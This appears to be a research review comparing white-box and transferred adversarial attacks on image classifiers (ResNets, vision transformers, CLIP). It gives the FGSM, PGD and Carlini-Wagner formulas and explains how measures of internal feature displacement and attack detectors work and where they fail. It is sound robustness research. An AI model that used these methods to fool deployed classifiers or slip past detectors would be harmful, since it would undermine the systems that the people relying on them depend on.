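# White-box and transferred adversarial examples: do they move a model's internal features differently?

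## White-box attacks, transferred attacks and the question about features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, each pixel of a photograph becomes a shade lighter or darker. A person sees no difference, but an image classifier (a neural network that assigns pictures to a fixed list of classes) switches from the right class to a wrong one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. More surprisingly, a fair share of the same images fooled networks that had not been used to make them, including networks trained on different data.

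An attacker who has a network's parameters can compute the change to an input directly on that network, which is a white-box attack. An attacker who lacks them can compute the change on another network and use the result unaltered against the target, which is a transferred attack. Both can produce a wrong label, but they may have different effects on the activations the attacked network computes before its answer. Any difference would matter in practice because some detectors look for attacks in those activations, and a detector tuned on one kind of attack might miss the other.

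### Source, target, budget and access

The source model is the one on which the attacker computes the perturbation; the literature also calls it the surrogate or substitute. The target model is the one that receives the perturbed image. In a white-box attack they are the same model. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, caps the change: for an image $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$, the attacker must keep $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. The choice of norm decides what counts as small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, work with the usual three: $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and $L_0$ counts how many pixels differ at all. An untargeted attack settles for any wrong class, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong class. (The "target" there is a class and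 has nothing to do with the target model.)

Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box if it falls in between. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only the model's outputs. It then explains the threat by transferability, although an attacker can transfer an image without seeing any outputs. *HAWKEYE* (Koo, Roth and Bagchi, 2019) classifies attacks by whether the attacker constructs the example on the target itself or on a substitute. Its black-box attacker has the target's training set, which would make the attack gray-box under NIST's definition. Where the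 example was constructed is the useful distinction for a question about features, because a network's activations depend on the image it receives, and the attacker's knowledge affects them only through that image.

"Black-box" also covers attackers who never build a source model. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends the target an image, reads the output, adjusts the image and repeats. NIST distinguishes attacks that use confidence scores from attacks that use only the predicted label, and says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Because the target's outputs shape the final image, this is not a transferred attack, and results on query-based attacks cannot substitute for results on transfer. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, separates the two and adds a hybrid class. Some hybrids start from a transferred image and refine it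 with queries, after which it no longer counts as transferred. Others use queries to make the source model more like the target. The resulting image does transfer, but from a source that was adjusted using the target's outputs.

### How attackers compute a perturbation

Why should a tiny change do anything? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answer with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Move every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any one pixel stays at $\epsilon$ however big the image is, while the effect grows with $n$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same idea to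 a whole network by treating it as linear near $x$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the source model's parameters, $y$ for the correct class and $L$ for the loss, which is high when the model does badly. The attack takes one gradient computation. In its best-known demonstration, $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph.

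Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The set $S$ contains all perturbations within the budget, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the image back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The attack usually starts from a random point in that region. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it many times on the same image, the final losses were nearly equal, but the end points were far apart, with angles of close to 90 degrees between them.

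The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. It has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the source model's raw score for class $i$ (its logit), $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and a binary search finds a suitable $c$. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far class $t$ must lead before $f$ stops falling. At $\kappa = 0$ the search ends as soon as the image has barely crossed into the wrong class. A larger $\kappa$ pushes it deeper in.

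Carlini and Wagner proposed high $\kappa$ as a way to make attacks transfer. They trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and transfer success rose linearly with $\kappa$ until it levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which covers 18 larger classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, reports only a slight gain from raising $\kappa$, and the attack still transferred worse than an iterated FGSM. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested the attack on Amazon's and Baidu's commercial vision services and concluded that $\kappa$ neither predicts transfer well nor improves it much. In *TREND* (2020), a higher $\kappa$ did improve transfer, but it also enlarged the perturbation under both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Comparing white-box images at $\kappa = 0$ with transferred images at $\kappa = 30$ would therefore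 partly mean comparing small perturbations with large ones.

### Where the features are

Internal features are the activations a model's layers compute before the final output. The two families of image classifier relevant here arrange their features differently.

A ResNet, or residual network, is a convolutional network. Each layer slides small filters across the image, so a unit in an early layer responds to a small neighbourhood, and this area grows layer by layer until it covers the whole image. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built the network from blocks with skip connections. A block receives $h$, computes $F(h)$ and passes on $F(h) + h$. In the 50-layer version, a 224×224 image goes through four stages of blocks, whose outputs form grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 positions. The number of channels at each position grows from 256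 to 2,048 across the stages. The network then averages the last grid into one vector of 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer converts that vector into class scores.

A vision transformer has no such shrinking grid. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and turn each one into a vector, called a token. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 image gives 196 tokens. An additional vector, the class token, starts out the same for every image. In the base model, all the tokens pass through 12 layers, and each token stays 768 numbers long throughout. Every layer, including the first, has an attention block, where each token can draw on all the others, and a small network that processes each token separately. Skip connections run around both. Only the final state of the class token feeds the classifier; the textbook *Principles and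 Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as holding, heuristically, global information about the image.

Skip connections bear on how a perturbation travels. If an attack shifts a block's input by $\Delta h$, the sum that the block passes on shifts by

$$\Delta h + \big[F(h+\Delta h) - F(h)\big]$$

so the incoming shift carries forward and the block adds its own reaction. (A ResNet applies a further nonlinearity after the sum, and some of its skip connections rescale $h$.) *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found these connections highly influential in vision transformers. In the lower layers they mainly preserve the class token, and in the higher layers the patch tokens. A reading taken from the class token halfway up can therefore miss what an attack has done to the patches. It also means that 2,048 pooled numbers from a ResNet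 and 768 from a class token do not share a scale.

### White-box for one model, transferred for another

Whether an adversarial example is white-box or transferred depends on which model receives it. The attack formulas contain the source model's parameters, $\theta$, but no term for a target model. If PGD on model A returns $x'$, that same image is a white-box example when fed to A and a transferred example when fed to model B.

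Szegedy and colleagues had already laid out an experiment in this form. They computed perturbations of MNIST digits on each of several small classifiers and fed every set of images to every classifier. Two of these were networks with two hidden layers, of 100 units each in one network and 200 in the other:

| Perturbation computed on | Error of the 100-unit network | Error of the 200-unit network |
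|---|---|---|
| 100-unit network | 100% | 6.6% |
| 200-unit network | 20.3% | 100% |

Neither network misclassified the clean versions of these images or versions with larger random noise, so the adversarial perturbations account for all of the error. Elsewhere in the experiment, a heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial images made for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the clean images, so its error rate is not evidence of transfer. A transfer success rate should therefore count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

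Only comparisons down a column of the table compare white-box and transferred attacks in the same set of features, because the network stays the same while the source of the perturbation changes. Across a row, the images are the same but the networks differ, so any difference in features may come from the networks.

Mądry and colleagues tested a ResNet on CIFAR-10 against attacks computed on different source networks. They had trained the ResNet on attacked images with their correct labels, and it scored 87.3% on clean images. Seven-step PGD computed on the network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack cut accuracy to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, but only to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained only on clean images. "Transferred" attacks can therefore come from sources that differ in how closely they resemble the target, and a different architecture usually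 makes the source less similar still. PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss cut accuracy to 46.8% when computed on the network itself and 78.7% when computed on the independent copy, so it was slightly stronger than seven-step PGD as a white-box attack but much weaker when transferred.

White-box attacks are not always stronger than transferred ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both clean and attacked images. It misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples computed on itself and 19.6% of those computed on its undefended predecessor, so the transferred attack was slightly more effective.

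A claim such as "white-box examples produce scattered activations" is therefore incomplete until it names the model whose activations were measured. Any such signature can be checked by swapping the models. If images computed on model A and images computed on model B look different in B's features, both sets can then be measured in A's features, where the white-box and transferred labels are reversed. If the signature also switches from one set to the other, it depends on the relation between the source model and the model being measured. If it stays with A's images in both models, it is a mark of A as a source, perhaps a texture that A's gradients tend to leave in the pixels.

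### Three versions of the question

**How far do the features move?** Let $\phi_B(x)$ be the features of model B at a chosen layer. The feature displacement is $\phi_B(x') - \phi_B(x)$. We can test whether it is longer when the attacker computes $x'$ on B than on A, using the same norm and budget. Matching the budget does not by itself make the comparison fair. In the CIFAR-10 test above, many more white-box images than transferred images succeed, so an average over all images would mix the effect of the source model with the effect of crossing into another class.

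**In which direction do they move?** Two feature displacements of equal length can point toward different classes, or toward regions where no clean image falls. The angle between them has to be measured in B's features, where different pixel changes may still produce much the same shift, and two white-box runs should serve as the baseline. A right angle in pixel space between a perturbation from A and one from B is not evidence of a difference in kind, because repeated PGD runs on one model and one image already produce nearly perpendicular perturbations.

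**Can a detector tell white-box and transferred images apart from one input alone?** Researchers measure displacement by comparing an attacked image with the clean original, but a deployed detector has only $x'$. It must work without the original or construct a substitute, as Koo and colleagues do when they coarsen the incoming image's pixel values and compare the network's class scores before and after. Even a real difference in average displacement may be useless to such a detector if ordinary variation between photographs obscures it. Separating attacked images from clean ones is also a different task from separating white-box images from transferred ones. A detector could score equally well on the first task for both kinds of attack and still be unable to do the second.

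## How feature displacement is measured

A layer's features for a clean image and for its attacked version are two lists of numbers, and researchers have several measures of how far apart they are. Some need both images, while others use only the incoming image, as a deployed detector must. The single-image scores measure how unusual the image's features are compared with those of clean images, or how much the features shift when the detector alters the image, so they are not strictly measures of displacement.

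### Comparing an attacked image with its clean original

Let $\phi_k(x)$ be the target model's features at layer $k$, a list of $D_k$ numbers. The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance $\|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x)\|_2$, which is the length of the feature displacement. Cosine similarity treats the two lists as arrows from zero and compares their directions:

$$\cos\big(\phi_k(x), \phi_k(x')\big) = \frac{\phi_k(x)\cdot\phi_k(x')}{\|\phi_k(x)\|\,\|\phi_k(x')\|}$$

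Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so if every activation doubles, the similarity between the old and new vectors is 1.

*Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) applied both measures block by block to several convolutional networks, averaging over 1,000 image pairs, and divided the Euclidean distance by the number of elements in the feature map. That overcorrects for size. If every unit moves by the same amount, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of units. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, divide the squared distance instead, and then track how the result grows from one layer to the next:

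$$d_k = \frac{\|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon_A}$$

$d_k$ is the average squared change per unit, and $A_k$, the amplification, is the factor by which it grows between layers $k$ and $k+1$. Layer 0 is the image, and the last layer holds the class scores. The constant $\varepsilon_A$, set to 0.0001, prevents division by zero.

A made-up network with three small layers shows how the measures differ. (The amplifications leave out $\varepsilon_A$.)

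| Layer | Clean features | Attacked features | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | $d$ | Amplification from the layer before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | four units at 1 | two at 1.1, two at 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.995 | 0.01 | – |
| 2 | sixteen units at 1 | eight at 1.1, eight at 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 1 | 100 |

Between layers 1 and 2, the Euclidean distance doubles because there are four times as many units, each moving exactly as far as before. The other two measures stay the same. Between layers 2 and 3, the shift of a typical unit grows from 0.1 to 1. Because $d$ is a squared quantity, this tenfold growth appears as an amplification of 100, which is 99% of the total amplification across the two transitions.

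The amplification also puts a floor under a layer's Lipschitz constant, the most by which the layer can stretch the distance between two nearby inputs. Yun and colleagues derive

$$\sqrt{A_k\,\frac{D_{k+1}}{D_k}} \;\le\; \frac{\|\phi_{k+1}(x') - \phi_{k+1}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x)\|_2} \;\le\; L_{k+1}$$

In the example, the left side is $\sqrt{100 \times 2/16}$, or about 3.5, which is also the ratio of the raw distances, 1.41 to 0.40. The third layer must therefore stretch some changes by a factor of at least 3.5. One pair of images is not enough to tell how much it stretches other changes.

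### Scale, direction and noise

Dividing by $D_k$ corrects for the number of units but not for their scale. In a network with ReLU activations, which turn negative values into zero, multiplying one layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. However, this raises both $d$ at that layer and the amplification going into it a hundredfold, and lowers the amplification coming out of it a hundredfold. A large $A_k$ is therefore informative only when compared with the values that harmless changes to the input produce at the same transition of the same network.

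The problem is worse across architectures. If every unit moves by the same amount, the Euclidean distance is 1.6 times as long in a ResNet-50's 2,048 pooled features as in a vision transformer's 768-dimensional class token, even before accounting for differences in scale. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found that disturbances in a ResNet's feature maps were easy to see but difficult to quantify, and "nontrivial to compare" between models with different architectures or training methods. This is another reason to measure white-box and transferred images in the same target model and at the same layer.

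Length also conceals direction. Suppose the attack in the example had moved layer 3 from (2, 1) to (3, 0) instead of (1, 2). The Euclidean distance would still be 1.41 and $d$ would still be 1, but the displacement would point the opposite way. If the first unit favours the correct class, one change undermines the right answer and the other strengthens it. Cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features does not settle the matter either, because features can turn through the same angle toward many different classes. To compare directions, a researcher needs the cosine between two displacements that start from the same clean image:

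$$\frac{\Delta_w \cdot \Delta_t}{\|\Delta_w\|\,\|\Delta_t\|}$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the displacement under a white-box attack, and $\Delta_t$ is the displacement under a transferred attack. The value is −1 for the two alternatives in the example.

Any change to the pixels moves the features somewhat, so displacement alone doesn't indicate an attack. The control is random noise of equal size. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) compared the feature displacements caused by adversarial perturbations with those caused by random perturbations of about the same expected length, and found that iterative attacks moved the features significantly further.

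Random noise with the same $L_\infty$ budget as an attack can still change the image less. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$, while noise drawn evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has a root-mean-square change of only $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, or 58% of $\epsilon$. Some of the extra displacement under attack would then come from the larger pixel change. Adding or subtracting the full $\epsilon$ at random for each pixel removes the mismatch for FGSM. For attacks that do not use the whole budget everywhere, the noise can be scaled to the attack's measured $L_2$ length. White-box and transferred images may also differ in $L_2$ length under the same budget, so the same caution applies when comparing them.

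### Scoring one image without its original

A detector can replace the missing clean original with statistics from other clean images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training images through the network and record each class's mean feature vector $\mu_c$, together with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features scatter around their class means. A new image then receives the score

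$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\big(\phi(x) - \mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\phi(x) - \mu_c\big)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with a minus sign, so abnormal images score low. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the distance relative to the usual scatter in each direction. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An image 3 units from the mean in the first direction has an unremarkable squared distance of 1, while an image 3 units away in the second has a squared distance of 36. Euclidean distance would treat the two images alike, and Lee and colleagues found it clearly less effective. All classes share one covariance matrix because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, there are usually too few examples to estimate one per class reliably.

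Lee and colleagues compute the score at several layers and take a weighted sum, with weights fitted on validation examples. Using several layers matters because the nearest class mean may belong to the wrong class. If an attack moves the features at one layer to the middle of the wrong class, the image looks normal at that layer, no matter how far the features moved.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, uses the spacing of an image's neighbours instead. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, start from the fact that doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by two on a line, four in a plane and $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions. The rate at which a growing ball takes in neighbours therefore gives a local estimate of dimension. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance $r$ of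 $x$, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r\to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}$$

The first expression defines LID, and the second is the estimate used in practice, where $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ neighbours. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. The furthest neighbour is equally far away in both cases, but the second estimate is higher because all four neighbours are at nearly the same distance. Multiplying every distance by ten changes neither estimate, so LID avoids the problem of scale.

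Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have high LID. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push an image slightly off the thin region that clean images of its class occupy, and its neighbours then come from several such regions. They tested this with the Carlini-Wagner attack on a 12-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, drawing neighbours from batches of 100 clean images. They also paired each attacked image with one altered by random noise of the same magnitude. At the network's final output, the noisy images had nearly the same LID scores as clean ones, while attacked images scored significantly higher, so the size of the pixel change does not explain the difference. The difference emerged in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and the convolutional layers showed no usable difference. These attacks were white-box. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018)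 found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID was ineffective on examples computed on another network.

### How white-box attacks move features in convolutional networks

Yun and colleagues made the broadest displacement measurements, comparing clean images with altered versions in 12 combinations of dataset and model. The models were two ResNets and two VGGs (convolutional networks without skip connections). The researchers made the adversarial versions with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack (a standard suite of three gradient-based attacks and one query-based attack), and the benign versions with random crops, horizontal flips and random noise.

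For each transition between layers, they set a bound at the mean amplification under the benign changes plus three standard deviations. At least one transition exceeded its bound for 87.5% of attacked inputs and 3.6% of benignly transformed ones. On average, the largest amplification made up 70% of an attacked input's total. Its usual location varied:

| Dataset and models | Attacked inputs above a bound | Share of the largest amplification | Where it most often occurred |
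|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 / 34 | 97.5% / 89.8% | 89.9% / 75.8% | final features to class scores |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 / 13 | 95.8% / 96.8% | 67.0% / 62.7% | final features to class scores |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 / 34 | 83.5% / 84.1% | 59.8% / 50.8% | third to fourth stage |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 / 13 | 82.3% / 83.9% | 79.6% / 77.6% | fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 / 34 | 84.6% / 86.2% | 75.7% / 71.4% | third to fourth stage |
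| ImageNet, VGG-11 / 13 | 84.1% / 81.6% | 53.2% / 78.4% | image to first stage |

The gap between 87.5% and 3.6% is large, and differences in scale between layers cannot produce it, because each amplification is compared with a benign value at the same transition. The 70% figure is weaker evidence because it sums raw amplifications, which depend on each layer's scale, and Yun and colleagues report it only for attacked inputs. Benign changes might concentrate most of their amplification in one transition too, but at a lower level. The locations in the last column also depend on scale.

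The choice of benign changes also affects the result. A flip or a crop alters many more pixels than an attack with a small budget, and by much larger amounts. Since $A_k$ is a ratio, a change that starts out large has less room to grow, and may stay under the bound for that reason alone. Yun and colleagues show that such thresholds are sensitive to this choice in a related test, which combined the largest $A_k$ with a measure of how unstable the model's output was. A threshold that flagged 5% of noisy images also flagged 65.6% of cropped images and 54.3% of flipped ones. The same threshold caught 79.8% of attacked images, while one set on crops caught 96.1%.

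White-box attacks also differed from one another. The share of inputs with an amplification above its bound was 99.9% for PGD, 93.9% for FGSM, 79.8% for AutoAttack and 76.4% for Carlini-Wagner. These shares include attacked images that the network still classified correctly, so part of the spread may reflect failed attacks. In a separate experiment in the same work, on a ResNet-110, Carlini-Wagner left 47% of the images correctly classified, while PGD and AutoAttack left none. Failed attacks therefore cannot explain the difference between PGD and AutoAttack. Because white-box attacks can differ by more than 20 percentage points, a comparison of white-box and transferred examples has to use the same algorithm for both. Comparing white-box PGD with transferred Carlini-Wagner, for instance, would reveal little about transfer.

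### The same question in vision transformers

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) followed 500 attacked ImageNet images through the 12 layers of a ViT-base model. Their attack altered each image until the model's final class token resembled that of another, randomly chosen image, rather than aiming directly at a wrong label.

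In layers 0 to 2, the class token stayed very similar to its clean version by cosine similarity. The similarity fell gradually in layers 3 to 8 and sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the token came to resemble that of the chosen image. This resemblance is unsurprising because the attack optimised for it, so how late it appeared is more informative.

Patch tokens showed a similar pattern. In the early layers, 80 to 100% of them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean versions. The divergence began mainly in the small networks that process each token separately, and was later strong in the attention outputs. Tokens measured after the skip connections stayed more similar throughout, which is consistent with these connections adding a block's input back to its output. Measuring the same block before or after this addition could therefore give quite different displacements.

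Islam and colleagues also counted affected neurons. For each patch, they ranked the neurons in a layer by activation times gradient and counted those in the top few per cent for the attacked image but not for the clean one. With a 2% cutoff, the share of affected neurons peaked at 60 to 70% in the later layers before falling sharply at the end. Since each patch contributes at most 2% of the layer's neurons, this figure must either pool neurons across patches or give the share of the top group that changed.

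A further experiment by Islam and colleagues suggests that a small displacement can still be important. They damped the neurons they had identified and measured accuracy again. Damping only those in layer 0 brought high accuracy. When they instead started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until they included much earlier layers. The attack apparently depended on the early layers, even though cosine similarity had barely changed there. However, the study had no random-noise control, so it does not establish how much of the layer-by-layer pattern is specific to attacks.

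### Attacked images under added noise

Noise can also serve as a probe. In June 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, studied CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared feature space and classifies a picture by finding the most similar class description. They measured what they call latent drift:

$$\tau(x) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(T(x))\|_2$$

Here $\phi$ is the output of CLIP's image encoder and $T$ adds noise or applies another random change. Because $\tau$ compares the incoming image with a disturbed copy of it, a detector can compute $\tau$ without the clean original.

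Under weak noise, attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones. As the noise grew, this reversed, and attacked images drifted much more. The reversal appeared for uniform and Gaussian noise, in eight specialised image datasets and on ImageNet, and at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Strong changes of colour or geometry also moved attacked images further than clean ones. A detector based on drift should therefore flag unusually small drift if its noise is weak and unusually large drift if its noise is strong.

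Malik and colleagues explain the crossing by the shape of the feature space. The attack moves an image into a small region away from clean images. Weak noise leaves it there, but strong noise moves it out. Their accuracy figures support this explanation, since the attack cut CLIP's accuracy to 0.01% and adding strong uniform noise to every image raised it to 60.5%. Much of the large drift may therefore be the features moving back toward their original positions.

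The directions of displacement fit that reading. In a two-dimensional projection, the attack displaced features in one direction. Strong noise then moved the attacked images' features in the opposite direction, into the same area as the displacements of clean images under equally strong noise. This overlap is only suggestive, because the projection can hide differences in other dimensions. The crossing largely disappeared in two versions of CLIP trained on attacked images, which also fits the explanation, since such training should leave fewer isolated regions of this kind.

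It is unclear whether transferred images would show the same crossing. PGD found each of these positions by taking 100 steps on CLIP itself, whereas another model's gradients might leave an image nearer a class boundary or in a less isolated region. Malik and colleagues did not test this, and neither Yun and colleagues nor Islam and colleagues measured transferred images. The query-based attacks that Yun and colleagues used do not count as transferred. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) tracked the estimated probability of the attacker's chosen class at each layer, in both the source model and black-box targets, but did not track how far the features moved.

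## Why attacks transfer, and what that predicts about features

A perturbation computed on one network often fools a different target network, even though it was computed without using the target's parameters. Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one may be right. The two networks may have similar loss gradients, overlapping regions of error, or similar internal representations, or they may rely on the same fragile patterns in images. These explanations predict different effects on the target's features, but none is enough to show that a transferred attack moves those features less than a white-box attack does.

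### Aligned gradients

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines the transferability of an attacked image as the target model's loss on that image. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the source model's and the target model's loss with respect to the pixels of the clean image. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $\delta \cdot g_B$.

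Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the best single step is that of FGSM, which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. A white-box attacker uses the signs of $g_B$ and a transfer attacker uses the signs of $g_A$, so the target's loss rises by

$$\Delta L_{\text{white}} = \epsilon\,\|g_B\|_1, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{transfer}} = \epsilon\; g_B \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_A)$$

The $L_1$ norm $\|g_B\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. In a transferred attack, each pixel adds its share of that sum if $g_A$ and $g_B$ have the same sign there, and subtracts it if they have opposite signs. If the agreeing pixels account for 60% of the sum, the transferred step produces 60 − 40 = 20% of the white-box increase in loss. At 50% the target's loss doesn't change, and below 50% it falls. Under an $L_2$ budget, the ratio of the transferred increase to the white-box increase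 is the cosine of the angle between $g_A$ and $g_B$. Under either budget, the transferred increase can't exceed the white-box increase.

Demontis and colleagues add that the source's loss surface matters. On an irregular surface, an attack can settle in a local optimum that would disappear if the source were retrained on a different sample of the same data. They tested the account on images of handwritten 8s and 9s, with models ranging from linear classifiers to small neural networks. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations, and the errors caused by transferred attacks were closer to those caused by white-box attacks. Attacks from strongly regularised sources, which have smoother loss surfaces, transferred better on average.

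Two experiments deliberately changed how closely models' gradients align. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained 16 pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST. Training pushed the gradients of the outputs with respect to the pixels to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) also found that transfer fell as gradients became less alike, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Alignment therefore seems to be a cause of transfer. Some attacks may still transfer between the perpendicular pairs because gradients that are perpendicular at the clean image need not stay perpendicular as the attack changes the image.

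Large networks pose a harder problem for this account. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five ImageNet classifiers and found that untargeted attacks transferred well between them, even though the cosines between their gradients were close to zero.

The size of the perturbations may explain much of this. Those that transferred had a root-mean-square pixel change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, while examples with a change below 2 fooled the source but transferred poorly. If the cosine were 0.05, a transferred $L_2$ step would need to be 20 times as long as a white-box step to raise the loss equally, so a much larger perturbation can make up for weak alignment. A cosine of 0.05 would be far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Liu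 and colleagues noted that the gradient's direction changes dramatically as the distortion grows, so the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide over such distances.

### Overlapping regions of error

Liu and colleagues also moved a photograph of an anemone fish along VGG-16's gradient and along a random perpendicular direction, and mapped where each of the five networks stopped labelling it correctly. The five boundaries lined up closely, but only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong answers inside the correct region. An image in that hole is adversarial for VGG-16 alone, which may be why small white-box perturbations exist but transfer badly. The map covers only one plane through one photograph.

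Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the overlap by counting directions. They looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that all raise the source's loss enough to cause an error. If each of $k$ perpendicular unit directions must achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient direction's effect, then

$$k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

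This follows because the squared components of a vector along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length. For example, an attacker who wants 44 such directions must accept about 15% of the best direction's effect in each. A smaller budget leaves less room for inefficient directions, so the count falls.

With an $L_2$ budget of 5 on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled a fully connected source network. Of these, 24.87 also fooled a deeper fully connected target, which is where the often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions comes from. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions: 15.18 fooled the source, and only 2.24 of those transferred. The figure of 25 therefore describes one pair of fully connected networks,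 tested on simple images with a large budget, and we can infer little from it about ResNets or transformers.

The main consequence for features is that many different pixel changes can cause the same error. This is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that PGD runs on a single image ended at nearly perpendicular points. The count is based only on whether a change succeeds, so it doesn't show whether these changes also displace features in similar ways.

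### Shared patterns in the data

Networks trained on similar images may share vulnerable directions because the images contain patterns that are useful but easy to disturb. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, so their features are patterns in the data and need not be activations of a particular network. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, such a pattern is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

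$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful pattern that fails the second test is non-robust, meaning an attacker can reverse what it indicates about the class by slightly changing the pixels.

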